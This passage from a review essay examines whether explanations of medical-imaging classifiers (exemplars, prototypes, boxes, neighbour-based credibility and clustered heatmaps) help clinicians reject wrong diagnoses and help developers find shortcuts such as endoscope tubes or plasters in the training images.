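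Practice explains little of this gain, because the three readers who used the AI first still gained 20 points on average, compared with 27 for the five who used it second. Weighting the two orders equally gives an average gain of 23.5 points.

The prototypes may explain little of the difference either. The readers who had no prototype also had no bar chart, and anyone who copied the tallest bar would have matched the network's score. Experts largely agreed on how to classify these recordings, so the network probably got many of them right. The readers' comments also suggest that the predictions helped more than the prototypes. One reader found the probabilities useful, while another thought the AI was worst at finding comparable recordings.

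Barnett and colleagues say that the explanations help users decide how far to trust a prediction, but they report only overall accuracy. An average of 71 per cent could come from readers who always followed the network or from readers who caught many of its mistakes. A third round with the bar chart alone, and separate results for the recordings that the network got wrong, would have distinguished these possibilities. The experiment does show that non-experts can do much better with the complete system than on their own, which may be more urgent for a ward without an EEG specialist.

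### A typical X-ray or a box around the finding

The chest X-ray experiment came closest to testing a cluster exemplar. It randomly assigned physicians to one of two kinds of explanation. Some saw a whole X-ray from another patient, presented as a typical case of the predicted disease, with text saying that the AI had found the two X-rays similar. The others saw a box around the part of their own patient's X-ray that had supposedly led to the advice. Of the 220 participants, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training.

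Each physician read eight cases, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. They could open the X-ray in a proper viewer and accept, modify or reject the AI's suggestion. The table shows how often their final diagnosis was right.

| AI advice | With a box | With a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Incorrect | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

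When the advice was correct, physicians did clearly worse with the typical X-ray than with boxes. When it was incorrect, they did slightly better with the typical X-ray, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). Even if every reading is treated as independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 percentage points in favour of boxes to 11 in favour of the typical X-ray. The experiment would have needed about 330 readings of incorrect advice in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 26 to 36 per cent.

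If we take the table's percentages at face value, the typical X-rays lowered accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 2.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, they would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than three times out of four. A hospital might still accept some loss of accuracy to catch more dangerous errors, but it would want firmer evidence that the exemplars help catch them.

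Physicians spent about four seconds longer on the advice when it came with a typical X-ray, and they were slower to agree with it. The researchers interpret quick agreement as reliance without checking, which boxes encouraged whether the advice was right or wrong. Exemplars may be safer in that respect, but the extra time did not clearly improve the physicians' decisions, perhaps because they spent it comparing their patient with the example instead of examining their patient.

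When the AI correctly suggested a rib fracture, 45 of 70 physicians shown a box made the right diagnosis, compared with 42 of 91 shown an exemplar. A box can draw attention to a thin crack, whereas the broken rib in another patient's X-ray may be in a different place. When the AI wrongly called the same fracture a nodule, six of 27 physicians with a box and two of 31 with an exemplar got it right. The exemplar seemed better for a healthy patient whom the AI wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia, with 11 of 28 physicians right against six of 28 with a box. Across the eight cases with incorrect advice, physicians did better with exemplars in four and better with boxes in the other four.

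No group in the experiment received the advice without an explanation, so both kinds of explanation could have helped or harmed compared with advice alone. Three radiologists chose the typical X-rays by hand, so the experiment also doesn't show how a real network's exemplars would affect clinicians. The radiologists picked classic examples when the simulated AI was confident and subtler ones when it wasn't, so the effect of a typical exemplar can't be separated from that of a high confidence score. These exemplars were probably more medically relevant than the ones a clustering procedure would select, and they had no notes on the findings.

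### More confidence in wrong predictions

*Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023) introduced Proto-Caps, one of the two networks in the *FunnyNodules* experiment. Given a real lung nodule, Proto-Caps estimates how likely cancer is and gives a score and an example image for each feature. In one case from the paper, the network's prediction is wrong, and the example image for the nodule's edge looks very different from the nodule. According to the paper, such discrepancies raise suspicion and help the user assess the prediction, which is also the main hope for cluster exemplars.

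Gallée and colleagues tested Proto-Caps with six radiologists at University Hospital Ulm, four of whom had more than nine years of experience. Each radiologist rated 36 nodules for malignancy. They saw only the network's prediction for 12 nodules, the prediction and feature scores for another 12, and the prediction, scores and example nodules for the last 12. Half of the network's predictions in each group were wrong.

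When the network was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, the feature scores made little difference, but adding the example nodules made the radiologists less accurate. They tended to become more confident in wrong predictions as the explanation grew, while their confidence in right ones stayed about the same. A visible mismatch may have made them suspicious in some cases, but overall they tended to accept the network's errors.

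The rise in accuracy with right predictions and the fall with wrong ones are consistent with the examples making the network more persuasive. Better auditing would have raised accuracy for at least one of these groups of predictions without lowering it for the other. The radiologists were fairly positive about the examples. Three of the six said the examples helped them determine malignancy, and four said they made their work easier. They described the explanations as a second opinion and a reminder of the criteria they already used. One said the examples could draw attention to parts of a nodule that a first look had missed.

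This is the most direct evidence on the question, but also the thinnest. With six radiologists and six nodules, each type of explanation had only 36 readings of wrong predictions. Each type was also shown with different nodules, so a few misleading nodules in the last group could have produced the result. The radiologists worked from a single flat image, although they normally scroll through a three-dimensional scan and know the patient's history. Gallée and colleagues think this may have made them less confident and easier to influence. The network was also wrong half the time in this test, so the results give little evidence of how alert a radiologist would be to a network that makes one error in 14, as Proto-Caps does on its usual test data.

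Gallée and colleagues cite an experiment with tables and texts in which examples gave people better signals of unreliable predictions than lists of important features did. The tasks and participants were different, so the experiment doesn't refute the result with radiologists, but it is a reason not to assume that examples always make errors more convincing.

### Other formats in 2026

Two papers from 2026 compare ways of presenting an explanation, but neither tests exemplars. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung disease with advice from a conversational AI. The AI explained its advice with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most. The format also affected mental effort and speed, but not accuracy.

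However, accuracy had little room to vary. The doctors were right 97.5 per cent of the time with the more reliable version of the AI and 95.5 per cent with the less reliable one, perhaps because they studied each case first and then chose from only three diagnoses. They evidently rejected most of the bad advice, whatever the format. An experiment on auditing should use cases hard enough for the advice to affect doctors' accuracy.

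*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* covers a harder task, working out how far a cancer has spread. In interviews, an explanation that let radiologists check individual lesions helped them find local errors, but it didn't show how the AI had turned those lesions into a stage. A more abstract display often undermined their trust. An exemplar might have the opposite problem to the lesion-level explanation, because a note such as "stage 3" gives the overall conclusion about an earlier patient but doesn't identify the finding that the network has misread in the new one.

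### What the positive review covers

A review of 51 studies by Ud Din and colleagues is more favourable, with the most consistently positive results coming from 11 studies of example-based explanations. They suggest that examples make clinicians compare alternatives instead of passively looking at highlighted regions. Most of this evidence is not about cluster exemplars, which limits how far it supports them.

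Counterfactuals are the largest group in the category, with five studies. A counterfactual image shows what would have to change in the patient's own scan for it to receive a different diagnosis, whereas an exemplar is an unaltered scan of someone else with the same diagnosis. Two more studies used influential training images, which did not help people recognise a faulty model in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. The review lists only two studies under ProtoPNet, and one of them, the Ulm experiment, used Proto-Caps, a different kind of prototype network.

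The review's strongest evidence for example-based methods comes from Mertes and colleagues, who randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. Those shown counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, although Ud Din and colleagues count them among their 861 clinicians. Greater satisfaction with an explanation also doesn't show that people are better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

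Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to accept the AI's errors. The results were positive in two, negative in two, mixed in one and neutral in one. Both positive results come from spinal X-ray experiments by Cabitza's group, in which the AI gave the doctors no verdict to reject. The negative results came from other types of explanation. In one of those studies, ten clinicians followed the AI's predictions 86 per cent of the time whichever explanation they saw. In the other, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed.

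The mixed result came from the Ulm study, the only one of the six that tested prototypes. Ud Din and colleagues discuss it with heatmaps and similar methods, as evidence that those methods do little against over-reliance, but their own table of methods lists it among the example-based studies. If they had discussed it with those studies, the case for examples as a safeguard would have looked weaker, because the example nodules reduced the radiologists' accuracy when the prediction was wrong.

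The review's 51 studies don't include the experiments on fetal age, EEGs or chest X-rays. The review excluded studies in which people designed the explanations by hand, which would rule out the chest X-ray research in any case. That rule is reasonable for judging existing software, but it removes large experiments from a field in which two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer. The reviewers rated about 60 per cent of the studies at high risk of bias.

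For these reasons, the review's conclusion does not extend to cluster-centre exemplars. If examples help by making clinicians weigh alternatives, as the review suggests, an exemplar that always has the predicted diagnosis gives them no alternative to weigh. Adding the exemplar of the nearest cluster with a different diagnosis would give them one. To find out whether this helps, researchers would need to run an experiment comparing how many wrong diagnoses clinicians reject with both exemplars, with one, and with none.

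## Whether clusters and distances expose faults in the model itself

The reader experiments gave little sign that exemplars help clinicians reject wrong diagnoses, but clusters and distances may have two other uses. A hospital could use them to flag doubtful scans for a second reading. A developer could use them to look for patterns across thousands of scans and find out whether a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's marker.

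### Distance as a warning

Wingate and colleagues' rule for unusual patients, which requires both a large distance from every centre and an output close to 0.5, would miss a patient who resembles nobody in the training data but about whom the network happens to be sure. A more cautious rule acts on either kind of doubt. Let d be the distance from a scan to the nearest centre, and e the distance to the nearest centre with a different diagnosis. The hospital sends the scan to a second reader if

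d > T or d / e > 0.8

T could be the distance within which 95 per cent of the cluster's correctly diagnosed scans fall, measured on scans not used in training. Suppose T is 6.

| Patient | d | e | d / e | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 0.22 | Accept |
| B | 4.5 | 5 | 0.90 | Review: almost between two diagnoses |
| C | 8 | 16 | 0.50 | Review: unlike the training scans |
| D | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.18 | Accept |

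Patient D's diagnosis could be wrong even though it looks like the safest case in the table. The rule measures whether the network has placed a scan among familiar ones, which suggests but does not prove that the placement is correct.

To find out how well distance from a cluster centre predicts errors, the hospital has to count errors among both the flagged and the unflagged scans. Suppose a network makes 100 errors in 1,000 scans, and the distance rule flags 150 scans that include 60 of the errors. A second reader would then find errors in 40 per cent of the flagged scans, while fewer than 5 per cent of the other scans would be misdiagnosed. That would be a useful warning, but the network already supplies a probability with each diagnosis, and flagging the 150 least certain scans might catch the same 60 errors. Distances add useful information only if they catch errors that the probabilities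 miss.

### Scoring a prediction by its neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use individual training cases instead of centres, and look at every layer of the network instead of one late layer. For each layer, their method finds the k training inputs whose representations are closest to the new input's (they used k = 75). It then counts the neighbours, over all layers, whose label differs from a candidate label j:

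α(x, j) = number of neighbours of x whose label is not j

The count means little by itself, so the method compares it with the counts for a calibration set of labelled inputs held back from training. The score for label j is the share of calibration inputs whose count is at least as high. The method predicts the label with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility. It also reports a confidence, which is 1 minus the second-highest score.

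Suppose a network has three layers, and the method uses a new scan's five nearest neighbours in each. Of these 15 neighbours, 12 have the disease and three are healthy, so the number whose label differs from the diagnosis is 3 for "disease" and 12 for "healthy". Suppose the same counts for ten calibration scans are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The method predicts disease with a credibility of 30 per cent, because three of the ten counts are at least 3, and a confidence of 100 per cent, because none is at least 12. No other diagnosis is plausible, but the training data support this one less well than they support the diagnoses of most calibration scans.

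Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the networks' own. They then gave the digit network pictures of letters, which it could only misclassify. The method's credibility score averaged 6 per cent, while the network's own probability averaged 33 per cent. When they gave the house-number network photographs of animals and objects, the figures were 15 and 52 per cent.

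These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's advantage because the two scores have different scales. The networks gave most ordinary test images a probability above 80 per cent, so a probability of 33 per cent was already a strong warning. Credibility is designed so that up to about one in ten ordinary inputs will score 10 per cent or less. A fairer test would choose thresholds that give both scores the same number of false alarms, then count how many strange images each one detected.

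The neighbours can also suggest why a network went wrong. One network classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers had attributed this to his skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel looked at the ten nearest training images labelled "basketball". Seven showed black players and three white players, and many had a ball in the air. To test whether the ball mattered, they cropped it out of the photograph. The prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest training images now showed white tennis players on grass. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the error, perhaps along with skin colour. A developer could do the same with scans, using the neighbours to identify a possible cause and then editing the scan to test it.

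In medicine, the recent evidence concerns a different kind of score. MedFormer-UR, which Sibhai and colleagues tested on four types of medical image, estimates how much evidence it has for each diagnosis. Its uncertainty is

C / (total evidence + C)

where C is the number of possible diagnoses. With two diagnoses and one unit of evidence for each, the uncertainty is 0.5. With 50 units for each, it is 0.02, although both cases give a 50 per cent probability of disease. The score can thus separate a scan that the network knows little about from one with strong evidence on both sides. Sibhai and colleagues report that the gap between stated probabilities and actual accuracy shrank by 18 to 35 per cent. That makes the probabilities more useful for deciding which scans need a second reading, but it doesn't test whether distance from a centre, or disagreement among neighbours, picks out wrong diagnoses.

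### Clustering the heatmaps

A distance warning can't reveal a shortcut, which is a network's reliance on a spurious cue. One image classifier, for example, recognised horses by a watermark on the photographs. Researchers often call such a network a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's subtle cues.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which looks for shortcuts by clustering heatmaps instead of scans. The developer makes a heatmap for every image in a class, reduces each one to a coarse grid, and measures how similar each pair is. Spectral clustering then groups heatmaps connected by strong similarities, and the developer looks at a few images from each group. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts the method to large collections by plotting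 the results on a two-dimensional map, where an unusual group appears apart from the rest.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a simple demonstration. Half of the handwritten zeros in the training data were red, and all the other digits were white. SpRAy split the zeros into two groups, one that the network recognised by colour and one that it recognised by shape. A developer who saw only the heatmap of a white zero would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

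SpRAy partly avoids a problem found in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, where people tended to overlook cues that nobody had warned them about. The developer doesn't have to name the cue in advance, only to ask what the images in a group have in common. But SpRAy depends on its heatmaps, and some cues have no location, such as slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025). The same paper, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, also describes shortcuts that do have a location, such as the plasters that appear mostly beside harmless moles in skin-cancer data. A network that learns to treat a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a melanoma next to one.

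Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied 990 MRI scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it. Researchers commonly use software to remove the skull from such scans before training. The team's networks were right 81.6 per cent of the time when trained on stripped scans and 71.1 per cent when trained on whole heads. When the team reduced the stripped scans to pure black and white, which removes most of the texture of the brain tissue, accuracy was still 78 to 82 per cent. The heatmaps showed that the networks relied on the outline of the brain.

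Tinauer and colleagues call this a shortcut created by the stripping software. They have good evidence that the outline mattered, but unlike a watermark, the outline can reflect the disease itself, because Alzheimer's shrinks the brain. Some of the ten-point gain may have come from making real shrinkage easier to see. Clustering can show a developer what a network relies on, but someone who knows the disease has to decide whether that is a fault.

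### Comparing a case with the typical pattern

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) developed prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which come closer to cluster-centre exemplars. PCX treats each unit in a late layer as a detector of one concept, such as feathers or the colour red. For every training image in a class, it calculates each concept's contribution to the prediction. It then fits several overlapping clusters to these sets of contributions and displays the training image closest to each centre. The paper calls the centres prototypes, but unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, these play no part in the diagnosis.

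For a new image with contributions ν, PCX calculates how likely such a list would be under the class's clusters, and subtracts the nearest centre μ:

Δ = ν − μ

Suppose the typical polyp image has contributions of 0.6 from the polyp's surface and 0.1 from an instrument, and a new image has 0.2 and 0.5. From the differences of −0.4 and +0.4, a developer can see that the image is unusual and that the network is relying too little on the polyp and too much on the instrument, which an exemplar alone would not show.

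Cluster-centre exemplars come from clusters of latent representations rather than contributions, and the difference matters. Dreyer and colleagues compared contributions with average activations, the nearest equivalent of latent representations, by testing how well clusters of each separated everyday photographs of familiar classes from those of similar but unfamiliar ones. They measured the chance that an unfamiliar image got a more suspicious score than a familiar one, which would be 50 per cent by guessing. On three networks, contributions scored 71 to 83 per cent and average activations scored 56 to 61 per cent.

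They also trained three networks to classify birds and showed them images from four unrelated collections, which gives 12 results for each method.

| Basis of the warning | Average | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own probability | 92.0% | 85.3% |
| Distance in the latent representations, adjusted for spread | 80.8% | 16.9% |
| Distance to the nearest PCX centre | 97.1% | 92.7% |
| Likelihood under the PCX clusters | 98.0% | 93.6% |

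The 16.9 per cent is much worse than guessing, because one network placed pictures of unrelated scenes closer to its bird classes than it placed birds. A hospital that used distances in the latent representations without testing them could likewise mistake the strangest scans for the most typical. Simple distance to a PCX centre did nearly as well as the full likelihood, so the choice of space seems to matter more than the formula. On two other image collections, a method based on the network's raw scores did slightly better than PCX on average. All these tests involved unfamiliar images, but most wrong diagnoses in a hospital probably involve ordinary patients.

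PCX can reveal faults in the typical pattern as well as in unusual images. In a widely used photo collection, the concept that contributed most to the typical "carton" was a faint Chinese watermark across the whole picture. A group of images showing cats inside cartons lay far from the centre, and the network had learned to use cat features as evidence for a carton.

### An instrument that looked like health

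Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, applied PCX to a network that labels images from inside the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. The network correctly labelled 95.3 per cent of test images from its own collection and 88.0 per cent of images from other collections. PCX produced four clusters for each label. Some abnormal clusters reflected inflammation or polyps that doctors had stained blue. The characteristic concepts of the normal clusters included the endoscope's insertion tube and a green inset showing the instrument's position.

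Neither the tube nor the inset is a sign of health. To test whether the network relied on the tube, Storås and colleagues cut tubes out of some images and pasted them into others. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3 to 78.3 per cent, so the share of them that the network called normal rose nearly fourfold. A pasted tube may sometimes have covered the abnormality and made the image look normal, but that can't explain why accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9 to 96.7 per cent. A rival method, which scores the importance of concepts that the user names, had rated instruments insignificant.

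The team also sent a questionnaire to five experienced gastroenterologists who knew something about machine learning. They largely agreed on what the images at the cluster centres showed, though the images were too small to examine closely. Three liked the PCX maps, one disliked them, and one thought they were useful for developing models but not for treating patients. They generally didn't find the maps intuitive. One participant noted that the stained polyps formed their own cluster and that such software often loses track of a polyp when its appearance changes. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations aren't ready for the clinic but can help developers.

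The five gastroenterologists' answers don't show that clinicians prefer concept-based explanations to heatmaps, though Ud Din and colleagues cite this study as evidence that they do. One chose ordinary heatmaps, one chose heatmaps or concept maps depending on the task, one wanted a combination, one chose a concept-based display, and one wanted no explanation. The gastroenterologists weren't asked to find the network's errors, so the questionnaire also can't show whether they would have spotted the problem with the tube.

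### Subtypes of disease

An unexpected cluster is not always a fault in the model, since the Parkinson's clusters seemed to match stages of the disease. In *Clusters in Explanation Space*, Schulz, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations can recover such hidden groups. They merged known subtypes into two classes, trained a classifier on the classes, and clustered its explanations, which list how much each measurement contributed to each prediction. They compared the clusters with the subtypes using a score that is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

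For gene activity in tumours from about 8,500 people, clustering the original data scored 0.10 and clustering the explanations scored 0.68. For brain measurements from 10,000 people in four age groups, the scores were only 0.04 and 0.15. The classifiers were collections of decision trees, not deep networks. The design may have helped the method, because the researchers put unrelated subtypes into one class and the classifier probably had to use different features to recognise each, whereas subtypes of a real disease may share most of their signs. Still, the tumour result makes it more plausible that the Parkinson's clusters reflected real stages.

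### Faults that look normal

Clustering exposes a shortcut most easily when the network uses it for some images in a class and not for others. If every scan in a cluster has the same hospital marker, the marker becomes part of the typical pattern, so new scans with the marker lie close to the centre. The exemplar looks like an ordinary scan from that hospital. Dreyer and colleagues found the carton watermark because they examined what made the centre typical. In another case, PCX treated a blurred, unrelated picture as a typical "Windsor tie" because many training pictures of ties were blurred and the network had learned to associate blur with ties.

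Small groups of images cause the opposite problem. *ICON decomposition* (2026) uses a public collection of 25,331 skin images, of which 184 (about 0.7 per cent) contain a plaster and 260 (about 1.0 per cent) contain a ruler. With only a few clusters, these images will probably be scattered among the others, like images from patients with a rare disease. More clusters would help, but Dreyer and colleagues found that the centres then become less stable.

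If a developer has already found a few images with plasters, Pahde and colleagues offer a way to find the rest. They calculate a direction h in the latent space for the artefact, much as Cai and colleagues did for SMILY's sliders, and give every image x a score,

s = h · a(x)

where a(x) is its latent representation. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and recalculate the direction. This saves a great deal of labelling, but somebody still has to notice the first few plasters.

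Errors like patient D's are harder to detect. A network close to neural collapse would place nearly all scans near some cluster centre, including many that it misdiagnoses, so distances would be little help in deciding which diagnoses to doubt.

A developer can plant a shortcut in the training data to measure how often an audit misses it. *ICON decomposition* adds an artificial microscope border to a chosen share of the images in one class before training. It also trains a second network on images without the border, so that network cannot have learned to use it. An audit should detect the border in the first network and not in the second. A hospital could run the same test on its cluster centres, marking all the scans in one class and then only some of them, and see whether reviewers of the exemplars notice the marker in each case.
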